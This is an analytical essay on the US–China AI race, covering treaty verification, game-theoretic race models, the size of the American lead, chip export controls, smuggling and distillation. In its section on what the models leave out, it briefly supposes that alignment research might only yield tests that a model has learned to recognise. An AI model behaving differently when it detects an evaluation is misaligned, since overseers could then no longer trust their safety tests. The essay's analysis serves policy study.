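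Such a deal needs working inspections, which do not exist yet. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each side would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's first declaration of its chips. He notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also thinks no inspection system can give a government a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or relative power change.

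### Better algorithms

Even perfect control of large data centres would eventually stop being enough, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train today. After a little over four years, someone could train it within MIRI's limit of 10^24. After about eight and a half years, it would take fewer than 10^22, and nobody would have to report it.

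Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement to about a seventh in one step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is sympathetic to restraint but predicts that better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

MIRI therefore proposes restricting the research as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it. Inspectors could interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. This approach was more convincing when they published the plan in November 2025 than it is now, because OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks on their own, and a secret project may soon need far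 fewer people. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections.

The AI Futures Project accepts that no deal can last forever. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the main US–Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group wants to solve alignment within ten or twenty years, before better algorithms or politics undo the agreement. The plan also makes hidden chips less useful by raising the limit on capability, because a secret project would have to overtake legal models that keep improving. Under a complete freeze, it would have to overtake only the models that existed when the freeze began.

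The falling amount of computing power needed for advanced AI is thus a strong objection to a ban lasting several decades, unless governments are willing to police research and perhaps eventually home computers. It is a weaker objection to a ten-year delay, which would still be much longer than any lead Aschenbrenner thinks America could have over China and would give both countries time to work on safety.

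### What pause advocates and realists both want

Aschenbrenner shares the pause advocates' view that superintelligence is dangerous and that nobody can yet control it. He disagrees with them about whether America should seek an agreement before or after it has clearly won the race to build superintelligence.

Both camps need secure laboratories. Theft of a leading model's weights could end a country's lead or ruin a treaty, because the thief could start from the stolen model without a large training run of its own. But the camps disagree about how much to keep secret. Aschenbrenner wants to hide American algorithms from China, while under Plan A the two countries would open much of their research to each other. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness as a way to learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

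Export controls also serve both purposes. Officials who track chips to keep them out of China learn where the chips are, and they would need that information to enforce a treaty. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends stricter chip controls to extend the American lead. It also wants the government to pay for verification research and for building a data centre that outsiders can fully inspect.

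Aschenbrenner's own plan would need such inspections. However large the American lead, the plan's eventual offer to China would not be credible unless each side could check what the other's chips were doing. An American government that rejected a pause would therefore still have reason to start work on the inspections now.

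## Whether a lead makes AI development safer

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both see a lead as time a country can use to work on safety. Their critics reply that pursuing a lead makes AI development unsafe. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have modelled both effects. In most of their models, a lead makes the leader more careful, but how much it helps depends on how badly the follower wants to avoid losing. A lead can also make the follower more reckless.

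### How a gap turns into safety

Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

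Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how bad the team thinks the rival's safe victory would be. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap, Δ, and chooses a safety level, s. The follower then has two options.

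1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
2. It can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. It has to make up the whole gap, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. It then expects almost s − Δ, because any success is its own.

The follower is indifferent between overtaking and staying behind when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e, where s is the leader's safety, Δ is the gap and e is the enmity. The follower would gain by overtaking if the leader chose more safety than this, and choosing less would add risk without benefiting the leader. The leader can choose complete safety once the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

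| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Doubling the gap reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity, so a policy that doubled both would leave the risk unchanged. A policy that widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would increase the chance of disaster from 60 to 70 per cent. Export controls might work like this, since they hold China back and may also convince Beijing that America means to subdue it. The formula does not show which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either on the scale it uses.

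Armstrong and his co-authors give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. The follower's dread of the leader's victory limits how cautious the leader can be. If the United States leads, its caution therefore depends on how Beijing sees an American victory, not on how much Washington fears a Chinese one. Reassuring Beijing, as Brundage and Werner propose, would let the United States be more cautious, just as a longer lead would. Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits would also help, but he wants to make it only after China can see that it has lost, when its temptation to cut corners has mostly passed. Amodei's wish to "contain and outcompete" regimes that reject his terms would have the opposite effect.

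The gap and the safety level use the same scale, where a gap of 1 is a lead long enough to achieve complete safety. If that took five years of work, Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would be a gap of 0.4, and at full enmity the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent.

The relevant lead is also the one over the nearest competitor, whatever its nationality. A longer lead over China would not make an American company safer while another American company was a month behind. If one law bound all American companies, as Amodei wants, the lead over China would become the relevant one, but only for the precautions that the law required.

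### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his colleagues expected some of their results, such as the benefit of lower enmity. They were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting corners. At full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

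| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Teams that know each other's capabilities take more safety risks when they are closely matched. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when teams are less hostile to each other and capability matters little to who wins.

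Extra teams nearly always add danger, except in races where teams know only their own capability and skill matters greatly. In those races, more entrants make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that did not need to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar danger in a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is a safety argument for Aschenbrenner's single government-led project, separate from his worries about spies.

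The result on information may not count against treaties, which depend on inspection, because the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot change it in response to what they see. They can use information only to judge how close the race is. Treaty inspectors would report on what a rival is doing now, and a government could respond.

### How costly a disaster must be to stop a race

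On Armstrong's scale, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody will think this understates how bad a disaster could be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), sets no limit on how bad a disaster can be.

People who call the AI race inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

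The RAND researchers imagine two equal countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. They assume that one of the countries will build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

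A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone. The table shows one country's payoffs when c is below 2 and when it is above 2.

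| This country's choice | c = 1, rival careful | c = 1, rival accelerates | c = 3, rival careful | c = 3, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerated | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. When c is 3, it does better to stay careful if its rival is careful, but to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This would remain true if c were 300, because a country suffers the full harm anyway once its rival has accelerated. Fear of disaster can make an agreement stable, but in this model it never leads a country to hold back alone.

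In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) builds a theory on this last point. He assumes that the winner takes everything and that the race is already under way. Because a catastrophe would harm both players equally, the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out. A more harmful catastrophe therefore deters neither player and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players deploy AI although the expected result is worse than nothing. He objects that Abraham and her colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, when governments can still decide whether to enter.

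Tan's conclusion holds if restraint by one side would leave the world in just as much danger. This is nearly true of two laboratories that are a week apart and have equally dangerous systems. It is much less true of a country with a long lead, which could take time to make its system safe and still finish before a careless rival. His argument is strongest for an even race, which is also the case Amodei fears most. Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the winner share the prize, which in Armstrong's terms would lower the follower's enmity. The other is heavy liability for unsafe deployment, but no court could collect damages after human extinction, and Tan relies on the threat of liability alone to deter developers.

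Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect ordinary returns from their AI industries. Call the return to a careful country beside a careful rival C, and the return to one that accelerates beside a careful rival F. If both must stick to a fixed pace, mutual restraint is stable when

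((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the earlier numbers and c = 1, the square bracket equals 1, so careful development has to earn only 0.11 more per round than acceleration if p is 0.9, but 1 more if p is 0.5. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. The researchers keep p fixed, but if the chance of AGI grows as research advances, waiting to negotiate makes restraint harder, unless the fear of disaster grows as well. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to leave the bargain with China until late in the race.

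The condition that is harder to meet is that care must be profitable. A company that releases models sooner usually earns more, which would make C smaller than F and restraint unstable at any p as long as the dilemma lasts. The countries can escape this if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Then, while AGI is far enough off, restraint requires only that they earn more when both are careful than when both race. But this threat works only if each country can find out what the other is doing, which is why the RAND researchers strongly emphasize verification. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time and likewise finds that these risks could make cooperation possible.

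### Whether each side would hold back if the other did

Katzke and Futerman think the countries are already in the coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they start from the realists' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue from these premises that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it.

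They reason that an advantage can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast near the end of its development, because otherwise rivals would keep up or step in to stop the project. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the result, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army on earth. They add that a race could provoke a war and that even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it.

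If the realists are right about how fast AI will advance, their plan has a serious problem. A lead of a given number of months would provide the greatest military advantage when those months would do the least for safety. But a leader with more computing power as well as more time could do more safety research each month.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with made-up payoffs. If both countries refrain from building superintelligence, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a country thinks its rival will refrain with probability q. It expects 10q from refraining and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should refrain whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these payoffs, even poor inspections would give a country enough confidence in its rival to refrain.

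Another example in the same paper has a much stricter requirement for holding back. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its survival would therefore go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

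The two examples make different assumptions about success. In the first, a country that races alone does hardly better than a country in an open race. In the second, a controlled American superintelligence leaves America as secure as if nobody had built one. The case for lax inspections therefore depends on believing that winning would be nearly ruinous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but write that a "non-negligible" chance of it, of war or of political collapse would make both countries prefer restraint. Under the RAND inequality, a non-negligible chance is not enough, because a small expected harm leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place.

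*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for a country to refrain from building superintelligence. It sets the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at zero, the value of winning at W and the loss from catastrophe at D. A country that trusts its rival to refrain will also refrain if the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

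The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose. This removes the most common argument for racing, but only if the two countries trust each other. A commenter on the post objected that rulers might want victory as much as they fear catastrophe, for instance because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. Two governments that agreed exactly about the danger could therefore still have different incentives to race.

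*The Manhattan Trap* draws on research into why arms control is rare. Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they endanger its security. They work best when inspectors can easily tell the technology apart from civilian products and it is not widely used in the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, but they note that better algorithms could change this.

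That caveat matters more now that much of the progress comes from better algorithms. Companies also use the same chips and staff to develop their most advanced systems and the products they sell, so inspectors would have trouble telling when an ordinary commercial model becomes a forbidden project.

### How leaders and followers react to the same gap

The RAND researchers and *The Manhattan Trap* treat the two countries as equals, so neither analysis can directly answer whether a lead helps. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the gap back in. Their model has four main quantities:

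- the capability gap between the leader and the follower
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 if the loser fares just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, where a safe win is worth 1
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, σ.

Each country either pauses, which the researchers assume is completely safe, or races. Racing gives a country a boost of 0.15, measured on the same scale as the gap, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

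The appendix calculates how harmful a catastrophe (C) must be for each country to pause. In a race where the winner gets everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), two equal countries will each pause if the other does, provided C is above about 1.6. With a gap of 0.2, the leader will pause if the follower does, whatever the value of C, and will pause even while the follower races if C is above 1.4. But the follower becomes less willing, and joins a pause only if C is above 3.6, or above 4.1 when the gap is 0.5.

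The follower's reasoning is simple. If both sides are careful, it will almost certainly lose, so it has little to give up by gambling. The formulas give the following results when a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good:

| Gap | What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they do not | 0% or 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the follower races | about 6% |
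| 0.5 | The leader pauses and the follower races | under 1% |

At a gap of 0.2, the racing follower wins 38 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. At 0.5 it still races but hardly ever wins. A lead is therefore clearly better than a race between equals who don't trust each other. But a modest lead is worse than equality between rivals who do, because it destroys an agreement that would have removed the danger altogether. The bottom row of the table supports the realist argument, but a leader has to pass through the gap in the middle row to get there.

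Roussel and colleagues call the middle case "subversion". They present their paper as an argument that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and at high enough costs it is. If C is above about 4.2, the follower will join a pausing leader however large the gap is. Lowering the stakes also helps. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between equals becomes stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, since cutting corners is less tempting when it may not bring victory.

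In this model, two countries that pause still finish the race, and one of them wins safely. Such a pause resembles slow and careful development more than a ban, and a realist could accept it. The 15 per cent risk figure comes from surveys that asked researchers about AI in general, not about a race. The model also uses this figure to set how much speed a country gains by racing. Real shortcuts might be more dangerous than the model assumes and save less time, which would favour a pause.

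The weakest part of the paper is its claim that governments are growing more afraid of losing control. The claim relies on open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and the Biden executive order that Trump revoked.

In other models too, safety depends largely on what the laggard does. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard will use a risky technology before catching up only if the rivals are strongly hostile and the laggard is capable. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. It may therefore no longer work if the leader waits until it is far ahead.

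There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants race in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe choices either.

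The clearest pattern among the 338 people in the main analysis was that players took more risks after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead tended to choose more safely than those who were behind. The researchers looked for this difference only after their predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. It also depended on whether the player had just taken a risk. A risk in the experiment endangered only the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The result fits the theory that a lead makes the leader more cautious, but it is weak support for a national strategy.

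### Rivals who can see each other and respond

In most of these models, each side makes a single choice that it can't change later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, instead lets two rival firms change their speed of development at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the best AI model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

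When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer a stable strategy, but a more careful strategy is. In between, both strategies are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. If a firm slightly ahead slows to the pace of safety research and its rival does the same after catching up, both can continue safely from then on. But if the rival would race regardless, the firm that slows only loses its lead. In one numerical example, a leader who slows against such a rival earns about 1.5 per cent less than one who races at once, and even that small loss is enough to rule out caution.

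In the careful pattern, the leader gives up its lead for the sake of safety. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and then the two advance together, so the leader does not stay ahead as realists hope. The leader will wait only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing to protect its position despite the risk. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, partly because firms that keep pace with it then give up less growth.

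Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its newest model for a time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more attractive. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay before release is short enough. Armstrong and his colleagues found ignorance safest, but in their model teams could use what they learned only to compete harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to cheating by resuming the race, and that threat works only if the firm can see the cheating.

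This creates a conflict between two of the realists' aims. The secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants would also prevent China from knowing whether America had slowed down, and would give China less reason to slow down itself.

### What the models leave out

All these papers treat a country or company as a single decision-maker. But a president thinks about the next election and a company's leaders think about the next round of funding, and either may want speed when the country as a whole would gain from caution. Most of the models also assume that both sides see the same danger. If one leader thinks AI risk is a hoax, as Trump said in September 2026, that leader's side will act as if a disaster would do no harm, however much it would really do.

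Most of the models assume a lead from the start, so they treat one gained by skipping tests the same as one gained by withholding chips. Amodei's preference for export controls depends on the difference between the two. Armstrong's formula reflects that difference only through its term for enmity between competitors.

In Armstrong's model, teams can always make their AI completely safe by accepting a known trade-off. Nobody knows what aligning a superintelligence would require, or whether today's methods could achieve it at all. With extra time, researchers might find a solution, or they might only produce more tests that a model has learned to recognise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader cannot change the pace of safety research, so a pause gives that research time to catch up without speeding it up.

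The assumption most favourable to the realists is that the leader uses its whole lead to work on safety. The leader in Armstrong's model does so because it gains nothing from using the lead any other way. A real leader could use that time to win customers, build weapons or extend its lead, and it might believe that its AI was already safe enough.

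## How large the American lead is and whether it can be kept

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead of about two years, and Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months. In December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone can download was about three months behind the best American models on sale. The gap looks larger in cybersecurity, perhaps six months. To extend its lead from months to years, America would have to keep chips and know-how from China much more effectively than it has so far.

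### Estimates of the gap

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the day a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

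This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. A laboratory that launches a model two months behind and takes six months to release its next one will be eight months behind just before the second release. China's overall lag stays shorter than that if another Chinese laboratory releases a strong model in between. Most major open-weight models since 2024 have been two to six months behind at launch, including DeepSeek's R1, which was 130 days behind in January 2025.

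Other researchers have used different tests. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects the group's findings on general ability and cybersecurity. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared nine tests with public questions to eight with private ones.

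| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
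| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Every estimate is below the 12-month minimum Anthropic sets. A three-month lead would be too short for the six-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example.

The gap in cybersecurity matters most for national security, and it may be closing. AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. But a model that trails can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

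### Why the true gap could be larger or smaller

The measured size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, which probably explains why the gap doubles on private ones. Old tests also stop separating good models from better ones, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on a different set of tests for each period. On the 2023 tests, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o.

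Two indexes from the same testing firm can give different estimates of the lead. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55 for Kimi in October on another Artificial Analysis index, above Fable 5.1 at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so by this measure Kimi was less than two months behind when it went on sale.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect measure of what China can do. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, so Raschka's method would have put it 52 days behind on its first day on sale. Anthropic said in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models closed, and a count of open weights leaves those out. Raschka points out that American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Nobody outside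 the laboratories knows which omission is larger.

Distillation also complicates the estimates. If part of a Chinese model's score comes from training on American models' answers, the score overstates how far its makers could get alone. The measured gap could then widen quickly if American companies cut off access to those answers.

### Chip controls, smuggling and rented computers

Realists rely mainly on chips to keep China behind. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage can halve even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing much faster. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American advantage.

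China's chipmakers cannot get extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that under stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI companies.

Washington loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by default refused licences to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The conditions are strict, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Exporters must have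 the chips tested by a third party in the United States, check who the customer is, guard against remote use by others and certify that American buyers have enough supply.

Smugglers bypass the licences. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter, which supports Amodei's view that smuggling cannot supply an industry. But it is large compared with what China makes itself. China's output, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, would be worth roughly $18 billion a year at Nvidia's current rate of sales. If the charges are true, this one case came to about a seventh of that.

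Renting advanced chips was easier than smuggling them, and until November 2026 it was often legal. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance from May under which a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one, because the law covered the sale of chips and not their remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia.

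The rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when data centres abroad use advanced American chips to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot still launched each model two months behind, it would be 14 months behind by the end of a year-long cycle. That gap would be within the range Anthropic wants, but only if no other Chinese laboratory released a better model during the year.

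Early signs suggest that the rule works. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 soon afterwards. But many things affect rental prices, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off. Chinese companies have got around earlier rules, usually by getting access to the chips through another company.

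### Distillation and theft

To distill an American model, a laboratory needs accounts with an American AI company and enough chips to train on the model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said the practice lets companies avoid investing in their own training data. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that distillation was spreading and could undercut the chip controls.

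Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is hard to stop because those answers are what AI companies sell. A company can block suspicious accounts, but a careful copier looks much like a busy customer. It could keep its best model off the market, but it would lose revenue that pays for the next one. Legislation might help deter copying, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation in 2026, but an American law is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

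American companies nevertheless strengthened their defences against distillation during 2026, and this seems to have affected Chinese laboratories. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times's sources said that the stronger defences were part of the reason for its delay, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two measures together as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

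Kimi K3.1 Pro is the main evidence that Chinese laboratories can progress without copying American models. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories released only smaller, faster models for more than two months after Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation. Many people took this as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which came close to the leading American models while those defences were in place. Moonshot had already denied that the previous version, K3, relied on distillation, and credited changes in the model's design.

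Moonshot has an obvious reason to deny distillation, and the company could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers collected earlier. But distillation can't easily explain new designs, since a model's answers don't reveal how its makers built it. It probably saves Chinese laboratories time and money but doesn't explain all of their progress.

Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of model weights, and chip controls would limit what a thief could do with them. A country with one-eleventh of the computing power could run only about one-eleventh as many copies of a stolen model, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing AI research.

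American laboratories are at least guarded about what they publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could speed up other developers.

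Leaving secrets out of a report is much easier than protecting them from a foreign intelligence service. The task force on security against such services has not yet finished its plan, and the White House's Action Plan does not require the laboratories to have that level of security.

### Whether chips or algorithms decide the lead

The case for chip controls assumes that the lead in AI depends mainly on chips. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability "have historically come from simply using more" compute. Kaplan's December essay credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains. Both can be true, since Anthropic was describing more than a decade. But controls adopted now will affect the next few years, and Kaplan's account is the better guide to that period.

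Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) includes some figures from Kaplan's essay. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The improvement came from reinforcement learning afterwards, which also uses chips.

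Most 2026 Claude models were trained with under 10^26 operations. By the arithmetic behind MIRI's chip limit, 12,800 Nvidia H100s could do 10^26 operations in three months, and they would cost about $400 million at 2025 prices. Amodei himself thinks smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips. The controls therefore cannot be relied on to stop a company that knows how to do a single training run of this size.

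Finding out how takes many more chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. A country with 11 times the compute of another and equally good researchers would make progress about 2.9 times as fast. METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half, assuming the company also gave its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive.

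This supports Anthropic's argument that an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms. But the leader keeps that advantage only while its methods stay secret. If every new American method reached China after four months, through published papers, departing employees or spies, China would never be more than four months behind in methods, however many chips America had.

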